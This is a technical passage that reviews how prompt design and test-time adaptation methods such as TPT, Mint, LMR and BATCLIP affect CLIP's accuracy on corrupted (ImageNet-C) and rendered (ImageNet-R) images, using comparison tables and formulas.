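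$$w_c = \frac{\sum_{k} t_{c,k}}{\left\lVert \sum_{k} t_{c,k} \right\rVert}$$

There is still only one vector per class, so classifying an image takes no longer than with a single template.

Bao and colleagues compared one prompt template with a set of seven on ImageNet-C at severity 5. One of the seven was "itap of a {class}" ("itap" is internet shorthand for "I took a picture"). The other six describe the object as large, small or badly photographed, or as art, origami or part of a video game.

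| CLIP ViT-L/14, severity 5 | One template | Seven templates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 49.8% | 52.4% | +2.6 points |
| Fog | 49.7% | 52.7% | +3.0 points |
| Motion blur | 41.0% | 44.2% | +3.2 points |
| Gaussian noise | 27.4% | 29.1% | +1.7 points |
| Contrast | 35.1% | 34.5% | −0.6 points |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 39.6% | 41.6% | +2.0 points |

None of the seven templates mentions weather, so the gain on snow can't come from describing the snow.

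The corresponding gain in clean accuracy is less certain, because Bao and colleagues report 73.0% for plain CLIP but no clean score for the ensemble. Cherti and colleagues measured 75.5% for the same model. If the whole difference comes from using more templates, clean accuracy rises by 2.5 points and the gap hardly changes. If the gain is instead 3.5 points, the CLIP paper's figure for 80 templates, the gap widens slightly.

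There is also some evidence that the ensemble narrows the gap slightly. Bao and colleagues ran two adaptation methods, TDA and DMN-ZS, with the same seven templates. On corrupted images these scored about the same as the ensemble or slightly better (42.3% and 41.7%), but on clean images they were only 0.4 and 0.1 points above plain CLIP. If the ensemble's clean gain was that small, it narrowed the 33-point gap by almost 2 points. This evidence is weak because the adaptation itself could have lowered clean accuracy.

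The evidence that better prompts narrow the gap is stronger for renditions. With the single template "a photo of a {class}", Huang and colleagues measured 74.0% on ImageNet-R for CLIP's ViT-B/16. Wang and colleagues measured 77.8% for the same model with 80 templates, which is 3.8 points higher. The difference looks much smaller on clean photographs, where Maharana and colleagues measured 67.7% for this model with one template and Wang and colleagues measured 68.4% with 80.

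These scores come from three teams, and such comparisons can easily be off by a point. For example, Bao and colleagues list 72.7% on ImageNet-R for the same unadapted model. But even a 3.5-point gain on clean images would leave the gap no wider than before. The clean-image gain is probably also smaller on ImageNet-R's 200 classes than on all 1,000, because CLIP makes fewer mistakes there that a prompt could fix. So the ensemble probably narrows the gap on renditions, perhaps by as much as 3 points.

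Better text prompts might narrow the gap because some of the 80 templates name a kind of rendition, such as "a sculpture of a {class}". The averaged class vector for "goldfinch" therefore reflects sculpted goldfinches as well as photographed ones.

### Letting a program search for the words

People wrote those 80 templates by hand, and nobody knows whether they are the best ones. Wang and colleagues had a program look for better ones, using a method called AutoPrompt that other researchers had developed for language models. They call the result CLIP-Auto. Each prompt consists of a few word pieces followed by the class name, and the search works like this:

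1. Start with "A photo of a".
2. Classify a batch of labelled ImageNet training photographs and compute the loss, a number that is higher the worse the predictions are.
3. For each position in the prompt, estimate how the loss would change if another word piece stood there, and shortlist the 20 most promising replacements.
4. Try the shortlisted replacements from left to right, keeping the five best partial prompts at each position.
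5. Carry the best complete prompt into the next round.

The estimate in step 3 saves the program from running the text encoder on every word piece in the vocabulary. If $e$ is the vector for the current word piece and $e'$ the vector for a candidate, then

$$\mathcal{L}(e') \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + (e' - e)^\top \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$$

where the gradient $\nabla_e \mathcal{L}$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. One gradient covers all candidates for that position.

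One round turned the starting words into "lovely picture show the". The team ran 2,000 rounds at about three minutes each, or roughly 100 hours per model on one graphics card. They kept the prompts that did best on held-out ImageNet photographs and averaged their text embeddings. They kept from 7 prompts for ResNet-50x4 to 186 for ViT-B/32. Because the search uses ImageNet's labels, CLIP-Auto is no longer strictly zero-shot.

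Compared with the 80 hand-written templates, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points. The ImageNet-C figures are averages over all five severities:

| CLIP image encoder | Clean | Mean of 15 corruptions | Snow | Frost | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +1.93 | +0.79 | +0.58 | +0.84 | −0.03 |
| ResNet-101 | +1.51 | +0.50 | −0.12 | +0.27 | −0.64 |
| ResNet-50x4 | +0.20 | −0.45 | −0.33 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
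| ResNet-50x16 | +0.14 | −0.46 | −0.86 | −0.40 | −0.85 |
| ViT-B/32 | +1.76 | +0.73 | +0.36 | +0.30 | −1.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | +1.08 | +0.32 | +0.41 | +0.22 | −0.99 |

The gap widens for all six models. For ViT-B/16, clean accuracy rises from 68.43% to 69.51%, while mean accuracy over the corruptions rises only from 43.87% to 44.19% and accuracy on snow from 43.52% to 43.93%. The average drop therefore grows from 24.6 to 25.3 points. Retained accuracy also falls slightly for all six models, so both measures give the same result. The paper also reports a lower clean score of 66.94% for ViT-B/16 with the hand-written templates. With that baseline, the clean gain would be 2.6 points and the gap would widen more.

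On ImageNet-R, ViT-B/16's absolute accuracy falls from 77.82% to 76.83%, which is about 300 fewer correct labels out of 30,000 pictures. Hand-written templates are therefore the better choice for labeling cartoons.

Most of the gain carries over to new photographs that resemble ImageNet's. On ImageNetV2, ResNet-50 gains 1.9 points and ViT-B/32 gains 1.8, about as much as on ImageNet itself. On the drawings of ImageNet-Sketch, no model gains more than 0.02 points. The search apparently found wording that suits ImageNet-style photographs. Keeping words like "sculpture" would not have helped during the search, because all the training pictures are photographs.

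The searched prompts also don't make CLIP's predictions more stable as snow moves across an image. They change the snow flip rate on ImageNet-P by about 1 point or less for all six models, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100.

Class weights can matter a great deal. A linear probe changes nothing else, and it raised the best 2021 model's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points. So it isn't enough to say, as Wang and colleagues do, that prompts matter little because they only produce the class weights and CLIP's performance depends mainly on its image embeddings. A prompt search is more limited than a linear probe because it can only pick a few words that all the classes share, while a probe can move each of the 1,000 class vectors separately. With either method, fitting class weights to photographs lowers accuracy on renditions.

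### Prompts made of trained vectors

A search over real words is slow and clumsy, because words can't change gradually. Two methods that Kaiyang Zhou and colleagues published in 2022, CoOp and CoCoOp, avoid the problem by giving up on words. CoOp replaces "a photo of a" with $M$ trainable vectors $v_1, \dots, v_M$, so the text embedding of class $c$ becomes

$$g(v_1, \dots, v_M, \text{name}_c)$$

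where $g$ is the text encoder. Training adjusts the vectors to reduce mistakes on labelled images and leaves both encoders as they were. The vectors can end up at values that match no word in the vocabulary. CoCoOp adds a small network that looks at each image's embedding and shifts the vectors accordingly, so a cartoon and a photograph can get different prompts. Training still happens in advance, and nothing is updated during testing.

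Both methods are more flexible than the word search, which helps on pictures like the training examples but may not help on others. If the labelled examples are ImageNet photographs, CoOp has the same problem as CLIP-Auto, because the training favours whatever distinguishes the classes in photographs. A higher ImageNet-R score after such training wouldn't by itself show that the gap had narrowed, since the training is also meant to raise ImageNet accuracy.

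### Naming the weather

A prompt for classifying snowy photographs can mention the snow. An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, altered ImageNet photographs in 13 ways and added a description of the alteration to the prompt, as in "a photo of a {class}, upside-down". They averaged the text embeddings over several descriptions of each alteration, because people describe the same thing in different words.

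A longer prompt might help whatever the extra words mean, so they also tried wrong descriptions (such as "upright" for an upside-down picture) and strings of random characters. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Alteration | Accuracy with the plain prompt | Correct words | Wrong words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 33.09% | +1.41 | +0.47 | −0.15 |
| Frost | 31.08% | +1.55 | +0.68 | +0.83 |
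| Fog | 37.61% | +1.70 | +0.39 | +0.79 |
| Noise | 14.16% | +1.50 | +0.59 | +0.72 |
| Brightening | 60.81% | +0.60 | +0.13 | +1.23 |
| Greyscale | 59.51% | +0.47 | −0.03 | +0.16 |
| Average of all 13 | – | +1.16 | +0.57 | +0.64 |

About half of the average gain doesn't depend on the words' meaning, since wrong words and random characters also add around 0.6 points. The rest seems to come from the meaning, because correct words did better than wrong ones for all 13 alterations and better than random characters for 12. For snow, frost and fog, using the correct description adds roughly 1 point.

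This is the clearest case of a prompt that narrows a gap. The table has no row for unaltered photographs, but brightened and greyscale pictures are probably the closest to them. Wrong words in the prompt barely affected accuracy on those, so a prompt that mentions snow might barely lower accuracy on unaltered photographs while adding 1.4 points on snowy ones. Even if unaltered photographs also got a fitting description, the gap would probably still narrow by about a point. Most of the gap would remain, since accuracy is 33% on snow and 60% on the mildest alterations.

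It is unclear how closely these pictures match ImageNet-C's. The plain prompt's scores on snow and frost are within about 1.5 points of CLIP ViT-B/16's scores at severity 5, but accuracy under elastic distortion is 49%, compared with 13% for that model on ImageNet-C, so at least some of the alterations must be much milder than ImageNet-C's strongest level. The result is good evidence that naming the weather in the prompt helps a little, but the gain may differ on the standard snow and frost files.

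Maharana and colleagues did use ImageNet-C, at severity 5, but their prompts name blur and low contrast rather than snow or frost. They report how much their own adaptation method adds to each prompt, and subtracting that gives the accuracy of unadapted CLIP:

| Prompt, CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-C, mean of 15 corruptions | CIFAR-100-C, mean of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a {class}" | 23.2% | 31.8% |
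| "a low contrast photo of a {class}" | 23.6% | 32.1% |
| "a blurry photo of a {class}" | 23.4% | 31.5% |
| "a photo of a big {class}" | 22.4% | 30.9% |

The differences are tiny. Each score is an average over all 15 corruptions, so most of the pictures tested with "a blurry photo" aren't blurry. The scores therefore measure how well one prompt suggesting a somewhat poor image works across every kind of damage, and they don't show how much "blurry" helps on blurred pictures. The word "big", which describes no corruption, lowers accuracy slightly.

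Maharana and colleagues also object that choosing a prompt for each kind of corruption is impractical, because someone has to know what is wrong with the pictures. An and colleagues have a fairly good answer, which is to let CLIP's own scores choose the description. With $s(c, a; x)$ for the similarity between image $x$ and a prompt that combines class $c$ with description $a$, one of their two versions estimates the probability of each description by adding up over all classes:

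$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{s(c, a; x)}}{\sum_{a'} \sum_{c} e^{s(c, a'; x)}}$$

Choosing the description this way worked as well as supplying the true one, with an average gain of 1.17 points against 1.16. The gain was slightly larger for frost (1.73 against 1.55) and slightly smaller for snow (1.24 against 1.41). The user still has to list the possible descriptions beforehand, so there is no suitable prompt for a kind of damage the user didn't foresee.

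Prompts can also name the style of a rendition, but a single phrase suits ImageNet-R poorly because the set mixes many styles. For example, "a drawing of a {class}" fits a sketch of a lighthouse but not a plush goldfinch. An ensemble of prompts covers several styles at once, so nobody has to identify each image's style.

### Why words shared by all classes change so little

Correctly describing the snow in the prompt improves accuracy by only about a point. An and colleagues found that an image's similarity to the text generally rises when the description fits. The gain is small because the similarity rises for every class, not only the correct one.

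Suppose that adding ", in the snow" to the prompt moved each class vector by exactly the same vector $u$. The score of class $c$ for an image with embedding $z$ would become

$$z^\top (w_c + u) = s_c + z^\top u$$

The extra term is the same for every class, so it doesn't change the ranking. It doesn't change the probabilities either, a fact that Huang and colleagues use in their correction for classes that CLIP predicts too often.

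In reality the text encoder reads the phrase together with the class name, so the vectors don't all move alike. Write $u$ for the average movement over all classes and $r_c$ for whatever is left over in class $c$, including the effect of scaling the vector back to length 1. The new lead of class $c$ over class $j$ is then

$$s'_c - s'_j = (s_c - s_j) + z^\top (r_c - r_j)$$

and $u$ has dropped out. Only the leftovers can change which class wins.

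In the invented example from earlier, a picture of a frosted goldfinch scores 0.24 for "goldfinch" and 0.26 for "shower curtain". If adding ", covered in frost" to both prompts raises both scores by 0.03, they become 0.27 and 0.29, and the classifier still chooses "shower curtain". But web captions probably mention frost with birds more often than with shower curtains, so the phrase might instead add 0.04 to "goldfinch" and 0.01 to "shower curtain". The scores would then be 0.28 and 0.27, and the classifier would correctly choose "goldfinch".

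Mentioning snow in the prompt could also cause errors by favouring "snowplough" for any snowy picture, including those of goldfinches. The net gain of about a point is the share of labels the phrase corrects minus the share it makes wrong.

The formula may also explain why ensembles help on snow even when no template mentions it. Each template has its own leftovers, many of which come from quirks of wording unrelated to the picture. Averaging over templates cancels some of them. This helps with corrupted pictures because the top classes' scores are often only a few hundredths apart, so even a small leftover can decide the label. Changing the wording cannot, however, recover class information that the image embedding has lost.

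### Descriptions that differ from class to class

If shared words mostly cancel, words that differ between classes should matter more. CuPL, a 2022 method, has a language model describe what each class looks like and averages the text embeddings of the descriptions. The descriptions can include details that a template shared by all classes can't, such as a goldfinch's yellow feathers or a lighthouse's tall white tower.

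Huang and colleagues tried CuPL's descriptions with CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C at severity 5:

| Corruption, severity 5 | "a photo of a {class}" | CuPL descriptions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 32.4% | 33.0% | 0.7 points |
| Frost | 29.8% | 33.2% | 3.3 points |
| Fog | 35.8% | 37.4% | 1.6 points |
| Brightness | 54.0% | 57.2% | 3.2 points |
| Gaussian noise | 11.2% | 13.0% | 1.8 points |
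| Pixelation | 31.0% | 34.5% | 3.4 points |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 24.5% | 26.7% | 2.2 points |

Accuracy rises for all 15 corruptions. The average gain is close to the 2.0 points that the seven templates gave ViT-L/14, so most of it might come from averaging many sentences rather than from their content. A fair test would compare the descriptions with an equally large ensemble of ordinary templates on the same model.

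Snow gains the least, at 0.7 points. The scores differ by multiples of 0.02 points, which fits a test of 5,000 images. On that many images, snow's gain is only 34 more correct labels and could easily be chance. The difference between snow and frost is too large to dismiss as chance, but there is no obvious reason why descriptions of objects should help so much more with frost than with snow.

Huang and colleagues do not report clean accuracy with CuPL. Brightness lowers accuracy the least of the 15 corruptions, so CuPL's gain of 3.2 points there is probably the best available guide to its gain on clean photographs. If clean accuracy also rises by about 3.2 points, the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy would grow by 1 point on average, by about 2.5 points on snow, and not at all on frost. The share of clean accuracy that CLIP retains under corruption would rise slightly on average, from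 about 36% to 38%, so whether CuPL makes CLIP more robust would depend on the measure.

For someone labeling snowy photographs, the extra 2 points are worth having either way, since the descriptions only have to be written once. Moving to a larger image encoder, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, raised the same average by 15 points.

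## Does adapting the model during testing help more?

Adapting CLIP to the test images can raise its accuracy on snow and frost much more than better prompts do, but mainly if the method changes the image encoder. LMR, which Huang and colleagues published in 2026, adds about 9 points under the heaviest snow, whereas better prompts add 3 at most. With LMR, roughly three quarters of the gap to clean accuracy remains. On renditions, LMR adds no more than a good set of prompt templates does.

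These methods get no labels, so they have to learn from CLIP's own predictions, most of which are wrong under heavy corruption. Researchers call a prediction a pseudo-label when a method treats it as correct.

### Tuning the prompt for each image

Test-time prompt tuning, or TPT, trains prompt vectors like CoOp's, but on a single unlabelled test image. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, set out the procedure, and Bao and colleagues give the settings they used to test it:

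1. Make 63 randomly altered copies of the image with AugMix. With the original, that gives 64 views.
2. Classify every view with the starting prompt.
3. Keep the 10% of views on which CLIP is most confident.
4. Average the class probabilities over those views.
5. Change the prompt vectors by one step that makes the average more confident.
6. Classify the image with the new prompt, then go back to the starting prompt for the next image.

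Steps 3 and 5 measure confidence by entropy. With $\bar{p}_c$ for the averaged probability of class $c$, TPT lowers

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{c} \bar{p}_c \ln \bar{p}_c$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. Averaging first means that the views have to agree. If one view gives "goldfinch" 90% and "lemon" 10%, and another view gives the reverse, each has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69. A prompt that lowers the second number has to bring the two views together.

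However, the views can agree on a wrong answer. If CLIP predicts "shower curtain" for every confident view of a frosted goldfinch, TPT makes it more certain of that label. Zhu and colleagues similarly object that, with adversarial images, selecting views by confidence can't separate a confident mistake from a correct answer.

Shu et al. (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, report an average gain of 3.6 points on natural shifts, the group of tests to which ImageNet-R belongs. On ImageNet-C, the average gain is smaller. The ViT-B/16 results below come from Maharana and colleagues and the ViT-L/14 results mostly from Bao and colleagues, all at severity 5:

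| Image encoder | Method | Snow | Frost | Gaussian noise | Mean of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot, one prompt | 32.3% | 29.9% | 11.2% | 24.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | TPT | 33.9% | 32.1% | 8.5% | 24.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | Zero-shot, one prompt | 49.8% | 44.1% | 27.4% | 39.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | TPT | 51.4% | 46.3% | 27.2% | 41.1% |

TPT raises accuracy by about 2 points on snow and frost but lowers it on noise. With ViT-L/14, it reaches 41.1%, below the 41.6% that Bao and colleagues got by averaging seven fixed templates without any adaptation.

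That comparison puts TPT at a slight disadvantage because it started from one template. TPS, a 2025 method that adjusts the text embeddings directly, started from all seven templates and reached 43.1%, which is 1.5 points above the ensemble. TPT also gained 1.5 points over its own starting prompt. Tuning the text on each image therefore helps a little, but it doesn't change the embedding of the corrupted image.

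Several successors to TPT address its other weaknesses. In *Align Your Prompts*, Abdul Samadh, Gani and colleagues (2023) argue that lowering entropy does not account for the distribution shift itself, so they add an alignment step that does. According to *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025), C-TPT makes the model's stated probabilities more reliable without lowering accuracy, and Self-TPT runs 25 times faster with a thirtieth of the memory.

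### Changing the picture instead of the text

A visual prompt is a learned change to the input image. The simplest kind is a pattern the same size as the image, added to it pixel by pixel. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the pattern has about 150,000 adjustable numbers, far too many to fit reliably without labels.

Convolutional Visual Prompts, a 2023 method by Yun-Yun Tsai, Chengzhi Mao and Junfeng Yang, learns a small image filter instead, with less than 1% as many parameters. Tsai and colleagues report improvements of up to 5.87% over several large models, but that best case is weak evidence of the typical gain on snow. A small filter can sharpen a blurred outline or change the local contrast, but it applies the same operation everywhere in the picture, so it can't restore the part of a goldfinch that a snowflake covers.

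### Adapting the image encoder

The more successful methods change the image encoder, but only a tiny part of it. At many points in a vision transformer, a normalisation layer takes a vector $h$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and computes

$$h'_j = a_j \, \frac{h_j - m}{\sigma} + b_j$$

for each coordinate $j$. The scales $a_j$ and offsets $b_j$ are fixed after CLIP's training. Adaptation makes them adjustable again and leaves everything else alone. In ViT-B/16 they come to about 40,000 numbers, or 0.03% of the whole model. They can still do something useful, because lowering $a_j$ weakens whatever coordinate $j$ responds to, such as frost.

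Whether adaptation helps depends on the objective. Tent, a method from before CLIP, lowers the entropy of each prediction. This makes the predictions more confident, which does harm where most of them are wrong. Huang and colleagues found that Tent raised ViT-B/16's average accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 24.5% to 25.2%, and cut its accuracy under Gaussian noise from 11.2% to 5.1%.

### Mint spreads the predicted classes apart

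Corruption makes the embeddings of different classes more alike. Mint, a method by Bao and colleagues, is designed to reverse this by increasing the between-class variance, using pseudo-labels in place of the true classes. Mint calculates the between-class variance as the total variance minus the within-class variance, so increasing it pushes each embedding away from the average for all images and towards the average for images with the same pseudo-label.

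With 1,000 classes and a batch of 20 images, most pseudo-labels occur only once. Each image would then be its own class average, and the within-class variance would be zero. Mint therefore keeps running averages over all the images so far and averages the update directions over batches. After each batch, it restores the original encoder but keeps the running averages. It also mixes each text embedding with the average image embedding for that class. The image average gets a weight of 20% after 2,500 test images, and more later.

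The simplified model from the section on embeddings shows why changing the encoder can correct labels. At severity 3 in the invented example, goldfinch led by 4.7 on goldfinch pictures and by 0.7 on lighthouse pictures, so the classifier called everything a goldfinch. If adaptation halves the scale of the shared corruption signal, goldfinch leads by 3.35 on goldfinch pictures and trails by 0.65 on lighthouse pictures, so the classifier labels both correctly again. The between-class variance rises from 0.04 to 0.10.

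Bao and colleagues prove that, in this model, a step that raises the pseudo-label variance weakens the shared corruption signal. The step also strengthens the class signal, but only if the pseudo-labels depend more on the class than on backgrounds and random noise. That condition is doubtful for an encoder that labels 11% of noisy images correctly.

With ViT-L/14 at severity 5, Mint averages 47.0% on ImageNet-C and reaches 55.2% on snow. The plain ensemble of the same seven templates gets 41.6% and 52.4%, so adaptation adds 5.4 points on average and 2.8 on snow. On frost, Mint's 46.6% is slightly below the 47.9% of TPS, which does not change the image encoder.

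### LMR protects the near misses

Huang and colleagues built LMR around the finding that the right class is often only just behind the wrong winner. For each image, LMR collects the candidates $P$, which are all classes within 0.03 of the top score, and the five best classes outside that group, $N$. It then computes a margin between the two groups:

$$m = \ln \sum_{c \in P} \alpha_c\, e^{\kappa s_c} \;-\; \ln \frac{1}{5} \sum_{c \in N} e^{\kappa s_c}, \qquad \text{loss} = \ln\left(1 + e^{\gamma - m}\right)$$

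Here $\alpha_c$ is the probability of candidate $c$, rescaled so the candidates' probabilities add up to 1, and $\gamma$ is the target margin. One gradient step per batch raises the candidates' scores and lowers those of the five rivals. LMR ignores images whose top class has a probability below 30%.

The frosted goldfinch image scores 0.26 for "shower curtain" and 0.24 for "goldfinch". Lowering the entropy would reduce the score for "goldfinch". LMR avoids this because it counts both labels as candidates, but it hardly raises the score for "goldfinch" either. In Huang and colleagues' gradient formula, each candidate's share of the upward push is proportional to its squared probability, so "shower curtain" gets 98% of the push and "goldfinch" gets 2%. Moving "goldfinch" into first place therefore requires something besides LMR.

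Two other parts of LMR help with that. The first lowers the target $\gamma$ for classes that have already received many updates. With the ImageNet settings, the target is 4 for a class with an average share of the updates and 1.7 for a class with ten times that share. The second is the correction described earlier, which reduces the scores of classes that CLIP predicts too often. The margin objective alone raises the ImageNet-C average from 24.5% to 33.3%, and adding these two parts raises it to 36.1%. On CIFAR-10-C, the margin objective alone lowers accuracy by 3 points, so the other two parts are necessary.

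### How much of the gap remains?

The table compares accuracy at severity 5 with zero-shot accuracy on clean photographs, which is 67.7% for ViT-B/16 and 73.0% for ViT-L/14. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Encoder and method | Corruption | Zero-shot | Adapted | Gap before | Gap after | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LMR | Snow | 32.36% | 41.60% | 35.3 | 26.1 | 26% |
| ViT-B/16, LMR | Frost | 29.82% | 38.10% | 37.9 | 29.6 | 22% |
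| ViT-B/16, LMR | Mean of 15 | 24.52% | 36.08% | 43.2 | 31.6 | 27% |
| ViT-L/14, LMR | Snow | 49.9% | 56.3% | 23.1 | 16.7 | 28% |
| ViT-L/14, LMR | Mean of 15 | 39.6% | 50.4% | 33.4 | 22.6 | 33% |
| ViT-L/14, Mint | Snow | 49.8% | 55.2% | 23.2 | 17.8 | 23% |
| ViT-L/14, Mint | Mean of 15 | 39.6% | 47.0% | 33.4 | 26.0 | 22% |

These shares are somewhat too high, because adaptation also improves accuracy on clean photographs. Mint raises ViT-L/14's clean accuracy from 73.0% to 75.6%. Against the higher figure, Mint's average gap is 28.6 points, which means it closes only 14% of the original gap. Huang and colleagues don't give a clean score for LMR. If LMR also adds 2.6 points on clean photographs, its gap on snow with ViT-B/16 is 28.7 points.

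Using a larger encoder still helps more than adapting the model with LMR. Zero-shot ViT-L/14 averages 39.6%, compared with 36.1% for ViT-B/16 with LMR. Combining the two helps further, with LMR raising ViT-L/14 to 50.4%. Better text also adds a little. With CuPL's descriptions, ViT-B/16 with LMR rises from 36.1% to 38.1% on average, and from 41.6% to 43.8% on snow.

Huang and colleagues report that LMR raises ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 73.99% to 77.88%. If CLIP labelled every photograph of the 200 classes correctly, its drop in accuracy from photographs to renditions would shrink only from 26 points to 22. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the same encoder reaches 77.8% with 80 fixed templates. Huang and colleagues used one template, so their result shows that adaptation can make up for a poor prompt on renditions, but not that it beats a good one.

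### Better on snow, worse on cartoons

A method that improves accuracy on ImageNet-C can reduce it on ImageNet-R. BATCLIP, from Maharana and colleagues, adjusts the normalisation layers of both the image encoder and the text encoder. In each batch, it averages the embeddings of images with the same pseudo-label, pulls each average towards the matching text embedding and pushes the averages of different classes apart. It also lowers the entropy of the predictions. Most of the benefit comes from pushing the classes apart, which alone gives 30.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, against 30.7% for the full method. Pulling the averages towards the text embeddings alone gives 22.8%, which is lower than the accuracy without adaptation.

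BITTA, a 2026 method, builds on BATCLIP. It selects images by entropy and adds a term that makes the model unlearn from the least certain ones. Huang and colleagues ran both methods and LMR with ViT-B/16. The changes from zero-shot accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Test | Images in the stream | BATCLIP | BITTA | LMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, mean of 15 | 5,000 per corruption | +6.2 | +5.7 | +11.6 |
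| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | −0.3 | −5.1 | +1.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | −1.7 | −4.0 | +3.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | about 51,000 | −6.2 | −9.2 | +4.4 |

On ImageNet-R, BATCLIP scores 72.3% and BITTA 70.0%, both below zero-shot CLIP's 74.0%.

BATCLIP's results get steadily worse as the stream of test images gets longer. It keeps updating until the stream ends, so its mistakes probably build up, and its ImageNet-C results probably look good partly because each corruption ends after about 80 batches. This is only a hypothesis, because the tests differ in many other ways too. Comparing accuracy early and late in the ImageNet-R stream would be a simple check.

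Another possible cause is updating the text encoder. Both methods that lose accuracy on ImageNet-R do this, while Tent, Mint and LMR don't, and all three gain accuracy. CLIP's text encoder learned from captions of cartoons and sculptures as well as photographs, and updates based on wrong pseudo-labels could easily damage what it learned. Huang and colleagues used the same BATCLIP settings on both tests, so a lower learning rate might have avoided the loss.

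The newest method doesn't help renditions much either. *Covariance-Aware Scoring* (Tamang, Forouzandeh et al., 2026) introduces CARe, which leaves both encoders unchanged. It tracks which directions vary most across the test embeddings and gives them less weight when comparing images with classes. With ViT-B/16, CARe scores 72.9% on clean ImageNet, 3.3 points above SCA, the otherwise similar method it builds on. On ImageNet-R, it scores 81.0%, 0.2 points below SCA. The main experiments don't include ImageNet-C, though the same reweighting ought to weaken anything that frost adds to every image.

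We can't conclude from CARe's 81.0% that it beats LMR on renditions. TDA, an older method that stores confidently classified test images for comparison, scores 80.9% on ImageNet-R in Tamang and colleagues' tests, 75.5% in Huang and colleagues' and 73.9% in Bao and colleagues', all with ViT-B/16. That 7-point spread is larger than LMR's gain, so only comparisons within a single paper are of much use here.

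### Running time and batch size

TPT is slow because it processes 64 views of each image and then backpropagates through the text encoder for every class. Bao and colleagues timed the methods on 10,000 CIFAR-100-C images. Zero-shot CLIP took 21 seconds, Mint 67 seconds and TPT more than 23 minutes. TPT raised accuracy by 0.2 points and Mint by 8.3. Self-TPT would take about a minute if its 25-fold speed-up over TPT held on this test.

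Huang and colleagues measured the cost of adapting to one image at a time on ImageNet-C with ViT-B/16. The last two columns give the mean accuracy with batches of one and of 64:

| Method | Time per image | Peak memory | Accuracy, batch of 1 | Accuracy, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 11 ms | 0.6 GB | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| LMR | 46 ms | 1.2 GB | 34.7% | 36.1% |
| Mint | 56 ms | 1.2 GB | 30.3% | 30.4% |
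| BATCLIP | 511 ms | 18 GB | 17.5% | 30.7% |

LMR takes four times as long as zero-shot CLIP, which would still be fast enough for many uses. BATCLIP takes 45 times as long, because it has to embed all 1,000 class names again each time it changes the text encoder. Larger batches spread that extra time over more images. Maharana and colleagues report 0.2 seconds for a batch of 64, or about 3 milliseconds per image on their hardware.

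BATCLIP's accuracy also depends on the batch. With one image at a time, there are no other classes to push apart and it does worse than unadapted CLIP, so it is a poor choice for classifying single photographs as they arrive.

Mint's average accuracy also changes little in Bao and colleagues' own tests, from 45.8% with single images to 47.0% with batches of 20, but its accuracy on some corruptions changes much more, and in opposite directions. As the batch grows from 1 to 200 images, accuracy on frost rises from 43.4% to 49.1%, while accuracy on low-contrast images peaks at 49.4% and then falls to 42.0%. With single images, Mint is slightly worse on frost than zero-shot CLIP.

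### One corruption at a time

In the standard test, the model sees 5,000 images with the same corruption at the same severity, then resets for the next corruption. This makes adaptation easier, because what the method learns about frost from the first images applies to the rest. TPT doesn't benefit from this because it resets for every image.

Bao and colleagues also mixed all 15 corruptions into one stream:

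| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 59.0% | 35.8% | 39.6% |
| Mint, one corruption at a time | 71.0% | 44.1% | 47.0% |
| Mint, all corruptions mixed | 65.9% | 39.8% | 45.2% |

Mixing corruptions removes about half of Mint's gain on CIFAR-100-C and a quarter of it on ImageNet-C. This fits the simplified model, in which every image carries the same corruption signal. Huang and colleagues test LMR on only one corruption at a time, so its 11.6-point gain may also shrink if corruptions were mixed.

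LMR also depends on the classes being roughly balanced, as they are in ImageNet-C. Under its formula, the bias correction keeps changing the scores after every batch until CLIP predicts all classes equally often. If half the pictures at a bird feeder are of goldfinches, "goldfinch" would lose about 0.03 in similarity relative to a typical other class within ten batches at the published settings, which is enough to turn many correct labels into wrong ones.

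Huang and colleagues use one pair of margin settings for CIFAR-10-C and another for the other tests. Maharana and colleagues change the optimiser, learning rate or batch size between datasets, and Bao and colleagues double Mint's learning rate for the larger encoder. Choosing these values by accuracy requires labelled corrupted images, which users of these methods are assumed not to have. This seems to be a manageable problem for Mint, since Bao and colleagues found one learning rate that worked well across their three datasets and encoders. LMR is also fairly insensitive to its 0.03 cut-off, and it uses the same margin settings for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, so its gain on renditions doesn't come from tuning those settings separately for ImageNet-R.

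## Do the scores carry over to unfamiliar distortions and real weather?

ImageNet-C scores come from 15 computer-generated distortions and may not predict accuracy on other images well. A model's web training data may include similar distortions, so its score may overstate its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The simulated snow may also be a poor stand-in for real snow.

### Had CLIP already seen ImageNet-C's corruptions?

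Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests models on unfamiliar distortions. Its designers chose corruptions that ImageNet's training photographs lacked. But web collections such as LAION-400M already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a web-trained model that does well on ImageNet-C may do so because it was trained on similar images.

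They start by observing that CLIP does much better than ImageNet-trained models on older robustness tests. That is true of ImageNet-R, but on ImageNet-C zero-shot CLIP has no advantage over ImageNet-trained models with the same type of encoder, so exposure can't be the reason for one.

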